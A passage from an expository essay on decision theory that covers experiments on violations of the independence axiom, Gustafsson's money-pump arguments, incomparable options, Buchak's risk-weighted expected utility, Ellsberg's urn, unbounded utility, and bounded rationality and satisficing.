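Benjamin and colleagues, by contrast, never stated an axiom. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical investments for retirement, and presented the same decision in seven versions, each only slightly different from the next. One version, for example, showed a gamble that could lead to a second gamble, and the next showed a single gamble with the overall probabilities already worked out. If a person's choices stay the same across all six steps between versions, and their preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous, they satisfy expected utility theory, including independence. Students could therefore accept the reasoning behind independence one step at a time, without grasping the whole axiom.

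When a student answered two neighbouring versions differently, the computer displayed both answers and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later brought their answers into line 46% of the time. They also reviewed many pairs of answers that already agreed and changed these only 1.9% of the time, so being asked to reconsider wasn't enough to make them revise.

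Over the two sessions, the share of neighbouring answers that conflicted fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. Violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3% of the possible number. Some conflicts reappeared at the start of the second session, but fewer than at the start of the first, even among students who now faced different sums of money. This suggests the students had learned something more general than a set of corrected answers.

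The students' explanations were more mixed. When they made their answers consistent, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The second explanation fits Savage's account less well, because a person whose preferences have changed needn't have been wrong before. When students kept different answers, they said 57% of the time that the situations were different enough, and 25% of the time that some of the options were equally good.

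One step was an exception. Suppose a student must choose between a safe and a risky investment at age 50. The choice shouldn't depend on whether the student turned down a safe investment at 35 or never had that option. Students violated this principle about 14% of the time, both at the beginning and at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that anticipated regret may be responsible. Allais's first choice also asks people to give up a sure thing, so many people may violate independence at this step. The experiment can't confirm this, because its gambles used only probabilities of 25% and 50%, while Allais's riskier lottery in that choice has a 1% chance of paying nothing.

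### Rejecting an axiom or failing to understand it

People who keep a violation pass Gilboa's test whether they understood the axiom and rejected it or found the explanation too difficult. Several results suggest that difficulty matters. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, subjects were least likely to correct violations of dominance, independence and branch independence, the three axioms that involve mixtures of lotteries. Benjamin and colleagues got more agreement by breaking independence into simple steps. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people can recognise violations of simple rules but not of complex ones, even with the rule in front of them. But in the same discussion they also describe violations of independence as a rejection of the axiom, which is a different explanation.

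Comparisons between axioms are also of limited use, because each axiom was tested with different lotteries. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of the three transitivity problems, one option was clearly better than the others. People who violated transitivity there had probably made a mistake that was easy to recognise. People who violate independence may be choosing between nearly equally good options, and may have no strong wish to change their choice.

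In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, participants who scored higher on a cognitive reflection test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, were less likely to correct their violations of independence. The opposite would be expected if people kept their violations only because they didn't understand the axiom. Participants with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. Participants who dropped the axiom also took longer to respond than those who changed their choices, typically 41 seconds compared with 28. These are only correlations, and the slower participants may have been confused or undecided. But they don't support the idea that careful thought leads people to independence, and they suggest that some participants who corrected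 their choices were deferring to a rule.

Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Eli (2017) that addresses understanding more directly. Eli taught people the independence axiom, a rule based on Allais's reasoning and a third rule that favours the reverse of Allais's choices, and paid them for showing that they understood all three. Among those who did, the largest group then made Allais's choices. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for this group's choices. If they would keep those choices after seeing that they conflict with independence, expected utility theory is a false description of them.

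## Whether a reasonable person may reject the axioms

People who understand the independence axiom and still make Allais's choices are not maximising expected utility, but perhaps they ought to be. A survey of what people endorse can't settle this, because most people could be wrong. Defenders of the theory therefore need to explain why it is unreasonable to break an axiom deliberately and without miscalculating. Their main explanation is that an agent that does so would, in some situations, pay for something it could have kept for free.

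### The dean's three contracts

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with an example from 1955. A university has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A), and the dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank is worth more to her than the extra $500. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She bribes the dean with $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

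A candidate who knows the dean's plan can avoid this. She can foresee that if she holds B, she will pay to get A back. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave her with A and $60 poorer, while refusing it would leave her with C and $20 poorer. She prefers C, so she stops after the first swap.

Gustafsson gives a version that works even on people with foresight. The dean announces three offers in advance, and the meeting ends as soon as the candidate accepts one:

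1. She keeps A and pays $20.
2. She swaps A for B, free of charge.
3. She swaps A for C, free of charge.

If she refuses all three, she keeps A and pays nothing. But she knows that she would accept the third offer, since she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore get her C, so she would accept it, since she prefers B to C. Refusing the first offer would therefore get her B. She prefers A to B even after paying $20, so she pays. With a longer series of offers, the same reasoning can cost her more than a million dollars, as long as small changes in pay don't alter her preferences.

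The argument assumes that each of her preferences is strong enough to outweigh some small cost. It also assumes that she chooses only by what she can still get, whatever she turned down earlier, an assumption Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Finally, it assumes that her preferences are unreasonable if they would force her into a foolish payment in some possible situation, even if she never meets such a dean. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that because money-pump arguments rely on such assumptions, their conclusions are not theorems, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, which can be proved without them.

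The candidate could resolve to refuse all three offers, a strategy philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson replies that when the third offer comes, she still prefers C to A, so sticking to her plan means taking the contract she likes less. If she changes her preferences to fit the plan, she no longer has the cycle, and the argument has succeeded. She might also say that she dislikes being exploited, but Gustafsson thinks it is unreasonable to care about this for its own sake, because an opportunity she has already lost is a sunk cost.

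Cyclic preferences cause trouble even without a dean. If all three contracts are on the desk, whichever one she picks, she prefers another. She could adopt an additional rule for choosing among the three, but her preferences alone don't determine a choice. This is a good reason to think transitivity is a sound standard. Apparent exceptions often depend on how a modeller describes the outcomes, as with Maurice's holidays, so much of the dispute over transitivity is about applying the theory, not the concept itself.

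Gustafsson extends the argument to the other axioms, but needs further assumptions for each. All the arguments except the one for continuity rely explicitly on foresight and separability.

| Axiom | Main further assumptions |
|---|---|
| Transitivity, where the agent is indifferent between some of the options | Completeness; any small cost breaks a tie |
| Completeness | A small cost doesn't make incomparable options comparable; the agent avoids a risk that offers it nothing better in return |
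| Independence | Completeness and transitivity; making one possible prize worse makes the whole lottery worse |
| Continuity | The other three axioms; it is unreasonable to pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in the odds |

### Two careers and a small raise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other, and they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a small improvement to one should make it the better choice. But someone torn between the two will probably still be torn if the law firm adds $500 to the salary.

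If being torn counted as indifference, this person would violate transitivity. She would be indifferent between law and music, and between music and law with the raise, yet prefer law with the raise to law without it. It seems more accurate to say that she neither prefers one career to the other nor is indifferent between them, which violates completeness.

Philosophers disagree about how to explain the difficulty. Some think that one career is better or that the two are equally good, and that the person can't tell which. If so, completeness can still hold, and she can treat her doubt about their value like any other uncertainty. Others think that "better" is too vague to settle the question, or that the careers can't be compared at all. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang uses careers in accounting and skydiving as an example of a hard comparison. She holds that such options can be "on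 a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

On Gustafsson's reading, completeness doesn't require anyone to have ranked every pair of options in advance, just as a calculator doesn't need to store the sum of every pair of numbers. It requires only that the agent would arrive at a ranking if it compared them. The LessWrong participant who rejected completeness saw no point in comparing events that an agent will never choose between. That objection is therefore about a particular use of the axiom. The two careers are a more serious problem, because the person has compared them and still has no ranking.

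Suppose Leila, who is torn in this way, has an offer from a law firm. She could swap it for a place in an orchestra, and then swap back for the law job with $500 less. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she would end up with a worse version of the job she started with. However, she does not have to make both swaps, and a cautious person would refuse the first. Gustafsson therefore designed a series of offers that exploits this caution. As before, accepting any offer ends the series, and refusing them all leaves Leila with the law job for free.

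1. She keeps the law job and pays $500.
2. She keeps the law job and pays $1,000.
3. She swaps it for the orchestra job, free of charge.
4. She swaps it for the orchestra job and pays $500.

Leila can't compare the two options in the fourth offer, so she might choose either. If she refuses the third offer, she may end up paying $500 for an orchestra job she could have had for free, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to that job. If she is cautious, she therefore accepts the third offer. At the second offer, she would be choosing between the law job minus $1,000 and the orchestra job. She can't compare these either, so she might pay the $1,000. To avoid this risk, she accepts the first offer and pays $500 for a job she already has.

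Critics reply that Leila can protect herself by never choosing an option if she has already refused something she prefers to it. If she refuses to pay $500 to keep the law job, she will not later pay $1,000 to keep it. If she refuses the free orchestra job, she will not later pay for it. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to the law job or the orchestra job, both free, so she has no reason to pay.

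Gustafsson would object that this violates separability. By the fourth offer, the free orchestra job is gone, and he sees nothing unreasonable in Leila paying $500 for the orchestra job, since she doesn't prefer the law job to that. But Leila is safe as long as it is reasonable for her to follow the rule and she knows that she will. The rule never requires her to take something she likes less. By contrast, if the candidate in the dean's office followed it, she would have to turn down C for A at the third offer, although she prefers C. The argument for completeness is therefore much weaker than the argument against cycles.

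Someone might say that Leila has acquired a preference for the law job once she starts refusing to pay for the orchestra. There may be little difference between following the rule and having a new preference on the as-if reading, but there is a difference on the mental-state reading, because she still can't rank the two careers, even though her choices between them are consistent.

If some options really are incomparable, completeness is wrong as a standard, which is a failure of the concept. But much of the theory still holds. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that we can represent an agent who finds some options incomparable with a set of utility functions instead of one. Leila can rule out any option that does worse than another on every function in the set, so she will still refuse the law job at a lower salary when she could have it at a higher one.

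### Giving more weight to the worst cases

Someone who makes Allais's choices may rank every lottery but care about risk in a way that expected utility theory doesn't allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. One can't tolerate more than one cup. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but doesn't want to risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory can only explain the second drinker's choice by giving the second cup less utility than the first, which seems to misdescribe how much the drinker values it.

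The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a theory in 2013, risk-weighted expected utility, that separates these two reasons for caution. The agent lists a lottery's outcomes from worst to best, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which it will get at the very least. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the probability of getting at least that much:

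REU = *u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*₂) × [*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + *r*(*p*₃) × [*u*(*x*₃) − *u*(*x*₂)] + …

Here *p*₂ is the probability of getting *x*₂ or better, *p*₃ is the probability of getting *x*₃ or better, and *r* is the agent's risk function. If *r*(*p*) equals *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) equals *p*², the agent gives less weight to unlikely improvements. In that case, the coin toss is worth 0.5² × 2, or 0.5, to the second coffee drinker at one unit of utility per cup, which is less than the 1 unit from a certain cup.

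Suppose that Nora has this risk function, and that her utility for a prize is its square root, measured so that 1 million dollars has a utility of 1 and 5 million has √5, or about 2.236. Allais's first risky lottery gives her a 99% chance of at least 1 million, including a 10% chance of 5 million, so its value to her is

0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2.236 − 1) = 0.9801 + 0.0124 = 0.9925

This is slightly less than 1, so Nora takes the certain million. In Allais's second choice, the 10% chance of 5 million is worth 0.10² × 2.236, or 0.0224, and the 11% chance of 1 million is worth 0.11² × 1, or 0.0121, so she takes the chance of 5 million. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would value the first risky lottery at about 1.114, and so would take it.

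Prospect theory in its 1992 form explains Allais's choices with similar arithmetic, but Buchak offers her theory as an account of reasonable choice. Nora judges the probabilities correctly, and the risk function expresses how much she cares about worse outcomes compared with better ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to deciding how to share benefits fairly among one's possible future selves.

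The usual objection is that Nora can lose money needlessly when she makes choices in sequence. Suppose she already has a million dollars. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets and, if the number is 11 or lower, offer to swap her million for a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. She would accept, because she values the swap at (10/11)² × 2.236, or about 1.85, and the million at 1. Before the draw, she can foresee that this gives her an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, which is the lottery she values at 0.9925. She values a certain $990,000 at 0.995, so she would pay $10,000 to cancel the draw. Yet she could have kept the whole million by letting the draw go ahead and refusing the swap.

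Gustafsson uses sequences of this kind to argue for independence, and his argument doesn't need completeness or transitivity when the target is a plain reversal of preference like Nora's. Her payment also shows that she would give up money to avoid having an option later. Critics of theories like Buchak's make the related complaint that people who follow these theories will sometimes refuse free information.

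*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that defends Allais's choices, traces the argument for independence to a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and considers only what is still possible when choosing. An agent can therefore violate independence and avoid the money pump by giving up the second condition. Nora would decide at the start to keep her million, and would refuse the swap if it were offered. The essay compares this to keeping any commitment that has become inconvenient.

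The essay also claims that an agent can protect itself by predicting its own future choices and planning around them. Nora's case shows that this isn't enough, since she predicts her choice correctly and pays because of that prediction.

Resolute choice does save Nora the $10,000, but she has to explain why she would refuse a swap that she would gladly accept if someone offered it without the draw. She can answer that the other 89 tickets were part of the risk she took, and that she judges her risks as a whole. Gustafsson would say that the other tickets no longer matter once one of the first 11 has come up. Savage's reason for obeying the sure-thing principle was similar, since he also set aside the 89 tickets. A critic who doubts independence has much the same reason to doubt separability, so the money pump is unlikely to persuade anyone who wasn't already inclined to agree. It does show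 that if Nora violates independence, she must either pay to restrict her own future choices or sometimes stick to a plan that she would not make afresh.

This dispute is about the concept if Nora cares only about how much money she gets and how the chances are spread. But she may also feel regret, so that losing after turning down a certain million is worse for her than losing a long shot. In that case the dispute is about how the theory is applied. A modeller should treat the two losses as different outcomes, and her choices may then maximise expected utility.

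### The urn with unknown colours

In all these lotteries, the agent knows the probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn for which it doesn't. The urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a person chooses between the first two of these bets and then between the last two:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
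|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer to bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. These bets have known chances of winning, one-third and two-thirds respectively.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Let *b* and *y* be the person's probabilities for black and yellow. There are only two prizes, so an expected utility maximiser who prefers $100 to nothing takes the bet that is more likely to win. Preferring red to black means that *b* is less than 1/3. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow means that *b* + *y* is greater than 1/3 + *y*, so *b* is greater than 1/3. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since the two pairs differ only in what they pay if the ball is yellow.

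One response is that people need not have a precise probability for black. The evidence is compatible with any value from 0 to 2/3, so we could represent their beliefs with the whole range. Suppose they judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over this range, where $100 has a utility of 1. The four bets, in the order of the table, then score 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which fits the usual choices.

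The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives other reasons for imprecise probabilities. Suppose a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. This evidence doesn't seem to support any particular probability that the next item will be toothpaste. Or suppose someone can bet on two tennis matches. She knows that the players in the first are evenly matched, and knows nothing about the players in the second. She has no reason to favour either player in each match, so if her probabilities must be precise, she gives every player a 50% chance of winning. Yet it seems reasonable to bet on the first match but not the second.

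But judging bets by the worst case can be absurdly cautious. If the bettor's probability that a given player will win the second match ranges from 0 to 1, she will refuse to risk $1 to win $1,000 on either player, although taking both bets would guarantee her a profit of $999. A less pessimistic rule is to average the worst case with her best estimate. In Ellsberg's case, equal weights give the four bets values of 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 2/3, which still fits the usual choices. Some philosophers instead allow any option that is best under at least one probability in the range. This rule permits the usual choices, but doesn't explain why people make them so consistently.

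Gustafsson also has a money pump for Ellsberg's choices. Suppose a person holds a bet on red or yellow if a fair coin lands heads, and a bet on black if it lands tails. Whatever the colour of the ball, exactly one side of the coin wins, so she has a 50% chance of $100 no matter what is in the urn. After the toss, she can pay $2 to swap red or yellow for black or yellow, or to swap black for red. With Ellsberg's preferences, she swaps either way. But exactly one side of the coin still wins for each colour, so she has paid $2 for the same 50% chance. If she foresees this, she will pay $1 in advance to prevent the offer, though she could have kept her original bets for nothing. The same scheme works against Allais's choices.

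She could avoid the loss by deciding in advance to refuse the swap, which raises the dispute about separability again. The example is still a good reason to doubt that unknown chances are bad in themselves, because tossing a coin turns two bets with unknown chances into one with a known chance. It is a weaker objection to imprecise beliefs, because someone can think the evidence supports no exact probability for black without accepting a rule that makes her avoid the black bet.

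The urn challenges Savage's claim that a reasonable agent's preferences always determine a single probability for each event. It doesn't challenge von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice with known odds, because they took probabilities as given. The dispute with Savage is about the concept, unless people suspect that someone might change the balls after they choose. In that case, the modeller has described the bets wrongly, and it is prudent to prefer the known chances.

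### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Continuity rules out outcomes so good or bad that any chance of them outweighs everything else. Gustafsson gives the example of a person who prefers two candy bars to one and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death to get the second bar. This person would pay the same fixed amount to remove a risk of one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Because the person gets something for the money, Gustafsson calls this only "almost" a money pump. He acknowledges that an agent can violate continuity, satisfy the other three axioms and never accept a sure loss.

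Most people who say that they would never risk death for a candy bar will cross a road to buy one. They have probably misdescribed their own preferences, which is a failure of application. Someone who really values an outcome infinitely rejects the concept itself, but the consequences are hard to accept. In Pascal's wager, for example, eternal life has infinite value, so any chance of it, however small, outweighs every earthly good.

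Enormous finite payoffs can have nearly the same effect. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of lives it saves, and it can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a larger number. The gamble has the higher expected utility if it could save more than 10¹⁵ people. If utility has no upper limit, some payoff is always large enough, however small the chance. Even a choice of lunch could then depend on which meal is very slightly more likely to lead to some immense benefit.

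The St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, illustrates the problem. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 dollars if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds 1 dollar to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite, though hardly anyone would pay much to play. An agent whose utility is the square root of the prize finds the game as good as a certain 5.83 dollars. But if the prizes are 4, 16, 64 dollars and so on, their square roots are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. A utility function that flattens out can still produce infinite expected utilities unless it also has an upper limit.

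Expected utility can't rank two options if both have infinite expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant of the St Petersburg game, called the Petrograd game, which pays one dollar more whatever happens. It is plainly better, but both games have an infinite expected value. Mark Colyvan proposed comparing the two games result by result and averaging the differences, which correctly makes the Petrograd game better by a dollar. But his method doesn't determine how much a person should pay for either game.

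If we apply continuity to games with infinitely many possible results, utility must have an upper limit. Otherwise we could build a St Petersburg game with prizes in utility, and any chance of playing it would be better than any ordinary prize. A limit prevents this but creates another problem. Suppose an agent gives saving *n* people a utility of *n*/(*n* + 1,000,000), which never reaches 1. Saving 99 million people has a utility of 0.99, while a 99% chance of saving 8 billion has an expected utility of just under 0.99, so the agent should choose to save the 99 million for certain. With any upper limit, some outcome is so good that the agent would not accept a 1% risk of losing it, however much better the alternative.

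Another proposal, which also goes back to the Bernoullis, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. This blocks the long shots without limiting utility, but it violates independence, since an agent that prefers A to B will be indifferent between a negligible chance of A and the same chance of B. It can also be dangerous. An agent that ignores any risk below one in a million will ignore a one-in-two-million chance of death each time it faces one, but facing a million of them gives it about a 39% chance of dying.

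Whether this preference for long shots counts against expected utility theory depends on how one values additional lives. The axioms don't require anyone to count every life equally without limit, so a person whose concern for larger numbers levels off can use a bounded utility function. For that person, the preference comes from one way of applying the theory. Someone who thinks each further life matters as much as the last has a problem with the concept itself, because for them maximising expected utility means betting everything on a tiny chance if the payoff is large enough. The probabilities may also be part of the problem, since nobody can measure a one-in-a-trillion chance that a stranger will keep an extravagant promise. A promise also usually becomes less credible as it grows, and if its probability falls faster than its payoff rises, a bigger promise is worth less.

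## Choosing when the calculation is too large

A person who accepts all four axioms still has to find the option with the highest expected utility. The examples so far have had only a few outcomes each, so each sum fits on one line. Most real decisions have many more possible outcomes.

Suppose a picnic's success depends on 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it will rain, whether the road is open and whether a guest is allergic to nuts. Each combination of answers is a separate state of the world, and there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of them. If the planner needs one second to give each state a probability and a utility, evaluating a single plan takes 12 days. With ten more questions, it takes 34 years. Each added question doubles the number of states, so even a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more questions in the same time.

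The planner needs only 20 small sums if each answer adds or subtracts a fixed amount of utility whatever the other answers are. But rain ruins a picnic on open grass and hardly matters under a shelter, so the planner has to consider the questions of rain and shelter together. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) examines agents that cannot solve problems that computer scientists believe to be fundamentally hard. If such an agent also satisfies the expected utility axioms, its choices look like some form of bracketing, much like those of people who judge small bets one at a time.

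Some problems can be solved even when they have too many possibilities to check one by one. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, describes a presidential candidate who wants the shortest tour of the 50 largest American cities. There are about 3 × 10⁶² routes, too many for any computer to check. But in 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found the shortest tour of 49 American cities, using a method that rules out most routes without examining them. No such method has yet solved chess, which has about 10¹²⁰ possible games.

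### Savage's small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (2nd ed., 1972; first published 1954), Savage considers what applying his theory to everything at once would require. An agent would have to list every possible history of the world, choose a complete plan for the rest of its life, and then make no further decisions. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" and says that even a picnic or a game of chess is too large to plan this way.

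He therefore applies the theory to small worlds, which leave out most distinctions between states. In his example, a man making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth still in its shell. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. This small world has two states, since the egg is either good or rotten. If the man also doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, adding that question gives four states.

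Savage gives no rule for deciding which questions the planner should include. He writes, "I am unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds." He thinks the selection depends on judgement and experience, and that people largely agree about it in practice. But a planner who forgets to ask about nuts can do the rest of the calculation perfectly and still make a terrible choice.

Savage also found that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose Jones has a 50% chance of moving to a warm city, where a convertible would be worth 3 units of utility to him, compared with 1 if he stays. A ticket that wins the car if he moves has an expected utility of 1.5. The car is worth 2 units to him on average, so he values this ticket exactly as much as a 75% chance of winning the car in an unrelated draw. A modeller who treats "winning the convertible"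 as a single outcome will conclude that Jones considers the move 75% likely. Checking his choices against the axioms would not reveal this error. Savage thought people were unlikely to make it, but he could find no practical test for it that didn't refer back to the larger world.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, gives another reason for the restriction. Savage's axioms require a person's judgements to be consistent, and first judgements often aren't. To make them consistent, the person has to work out what they imply for every piece of information that might arrive later, and revise them until the conflicts disappear. This is possible only in a small world. In a larger one, an event whose implications the person never explored may be a good reason to rethink all their judgements rather than just update the old probabilities.

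### Good enough

In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that a limited agent should take the first option it finds that is good enough, a method he called satisficing. The term "bounded rationality" is associated with Simon, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses it for a wide range of theories of effective behaviour that do not assume perfect rationality. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) illustrates satisficing with a person who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. If every prize in the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, the person may take it without looking at the remaining five.

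Expected utility can itself determine what counts as good enough, once thinking has a cost. Suppose a traveller has a list of 20 hotels. The utility of each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and finding it out takes an evening of reading that costs 2 units. If the best hotel so far has a utility of *b*, the next one has a (100 − *b*)/100 chance of being better, and if it is better, the average improvement is (100 − *b*)/2. The expected gain from reading about one more hotel is therefore

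(100 − *b*)² / 200

This is 12.5 units when *b* is 50, but only 2 when *b* is 80, which just covers the cost. She should take the first hotel with a utility of at least 80.

| Method | Expected utility of the hotel | Expected cost of reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Read about all 20 and take the best | 95.2 | 40.0 | 55.2 |
| Read about five and take the best | 83.3 | 10.0 | 73.3 |
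| Stop at the first hotel worth 80 or more | 89.8 | 9.9 | 80.0 |

Reading about every hotel is hardly better than picking one at random. If reading about each hotel reduced her utility by only half a unit, she should keep reading until she finds one with a utility of at least 90.

This example also helps with Schwarz's odd result that an agent should never calculate. The traveller can compare only methods she can carry out, and she can't carry out "take the best hotel without reading anything" because she doesn't know which hotel is best.

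### Choosing a program instead of an act

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) applied this idea to the design of machines. A perfectly rational chess program would make the best move at every instant, which is impossible because finding the move takes time. A program that always finds the best move in the end is possible, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A designer could instead require the program to choose the best combination of thinking and moving on each turn, but working out which computations to run is often harder than the original problem.

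Russell and Subramanian therefore evaluate whole programs. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better in the environment the machine faces. It may still make bad moves, if any program that avoided them would do worse overall. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, with an automated mail-sorting facility as an example.

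Lieder and Griffiths note that a machine can always meet this standard, because the standard is defined by what the machine can run. But the designer may not be able to find the program that meets it. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, so comparing every possible program is infeasible for all but the simplest machines.

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to people. In resource-rational analysis, a researcher specifies the problem a mind has to solve, assumes a set of mental operations that take time and effort, and works out which method best balances results against that time and effort. The researcher then compares this method with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two differ. In one kind of experiment, people earn points by judging whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. They spend longer gathering evidence than the best balance of speed and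 accuracy requires, although research on decision-making has often concluded that people think too little.

If modellers can adjust their assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes after seeing what people do, almost any behaviour will look like the best use of limited resources. The rock's utility function has a similar problem. The assumptions need support from other evidence, such as how long each operation takes. Lieder and Griffiths present the approach as a way to discover how minds work, not as a new standard for judging people.

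### Deciding how long to think

Working out that the traveller should stop at 80 also takes thought. The rule gains her less than 7 units over reading about five hotels and taking the best. If deriving the rule takes more effort than that gain is worth, she should not derive it. But she can't know this without estimating the gain, which takes more thought, and so on without end.

Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by considering the agent's whole life instead of one decision. A designer can do the hard thinking once and build the result into a program that makes thousands of decisions. Lieder and Griffiths similarly suggest that people already have good methods for most decisions from evolution, childhood development and learning, so they rarely have to look for one.

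These replies explain how an agent can act well without an endless chain of deliberation, but they don't guarantee that it starts with a good method, especially for a kind of decision that neither the agent nor its ancestors have faced. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that adaptation has limits, and that people may need "heuristics for choosing heuristics". Binmore, following Simon, says that we have no formal model of how an agent should divide its limited computing power among the possibilities it might explore. So an agent cannot use expected utility to justify every step of its thinking, although an observer with more time can use it to compare the methods the agent might have followed.

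### Moral rules as stored results

One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that flat moral rules are computational shortcuts. On this view, a parent who forbids stealing is passing on what others have learned about its consequences, so the child doesn't have to learn from experience that the tribe punishes thieves.

Rules can save effort. Suppose that in one case out of 100, breaking a promise would produce 10 more units of utility than keeping it, and that checking each case reduces utility by 1 unit. Someone who checks all 100 promises loses 100 units to gain 10. Keeping every promise without checking is better, even though it is the wrong choice once.

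But this doesn't show that anyone arrived at the rule by calculation. A rule against stealing could have spread because groups that followed it did well, just as leaves grow towards the sun without working out where it is. Another participant attributed moral behaviour to evolved dispositions to cooperate. It is also unclear whose utility the rule is supposed to maximise, since it might protect the tribe's property at the child's expense. According to Russell and Subramanian, philosophers moved from judging single acts to judging general rules because of conflicts between what is rational for an individual and what is rational for society, not because calculation was difficult.

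One could test the suggestion by asking what people do when the original reason for a rule no longer applies. Someone who would break a promise if they were certain that nobody would be worse off is using the rule as a shortcut, whereas someone who would still keep a promise to a dead friend cares about the promise itself. In the second case, a modeller should count the broken promise as part of the outcome instead of treating the rule as a substitute for calculating.

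### Implications that nobody can work out

Another participant claimed that an AI will need heuristics however much computing power it has, because it will never see every implication of what it knows. The participant called these heuristics the counterparts of flat moral rules.

Savage excludes this kind of ignorance from his theory. Suppose a bet pays 100 dollars if the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is 7. Logic alone determines the digit, so the bet pays the same amount in every state of the world, and an agent that satisfies Savage's axioms must value it at either 100 dollars or nothing. But a person who can't compute the digit could sensibly treat the bet as having a 10% chance of winning. Savage accepted that a perfectly logical person could not be uncertain about a mathematical statement that can be proved or disproved, and he doubted that a fully formal theory of the probability of mathematical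 conjectures was possible. He noted that the statistician Bruno de Finetti was more optimistic, and that the philosopher Ian Hacking had argued in 1967 that a formal theory might include such uncertainty.

The participant's claim is true of any machine anyone could build. Even unlimited time would not be enough, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But the heuristics can be rules for estimating probabilities rather than anything like moral rules. For example, a machine can give each unknown digit a 10% chance and use that figure in an ordinary expected utility calculation. Its probabilities are then no longer guaranteed to be consistent. If it fails to notice that two statements are equivalent, it may give them different probabilities, and someone who notices can make a sure profit by betting against it.

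### Out of reach, or the wrong standard

If nobody can do the full calculation, perhaps the standard is sound and everyone falls short of it. Gigerenzer argues instead that the axioms have authority only in small worlds, if anywhere, because people can't be obliged to do the impossible. Even checking for consistency quickly becomes unmanageable. Comparing every pair of ten websites takes 45 comparisons, while comparing every pair of the roughly 1.09 billion that existed in 2016 would take about 6 × 10¹⁷. (On Gustafsson's reading of completeness, an agent doesn't have to make these comparisons in advance. The numbers show that it can't verify its own consistency, which is a weaker conclusion.)

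Gigerenzer also argues that inconsistency seems to do people little harm. He cites a review by Arkes and colleagues (2016), who found over 100 studies of intransitive choices but no case of anyone being repeatedly exploited because of them. Berg and colleagues (2011) found that people who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more than people who didn't. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011) argue in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?* that judgements based on simple heuristics can be as accurate as, or more accurate than, those from methods that use more information and computation.

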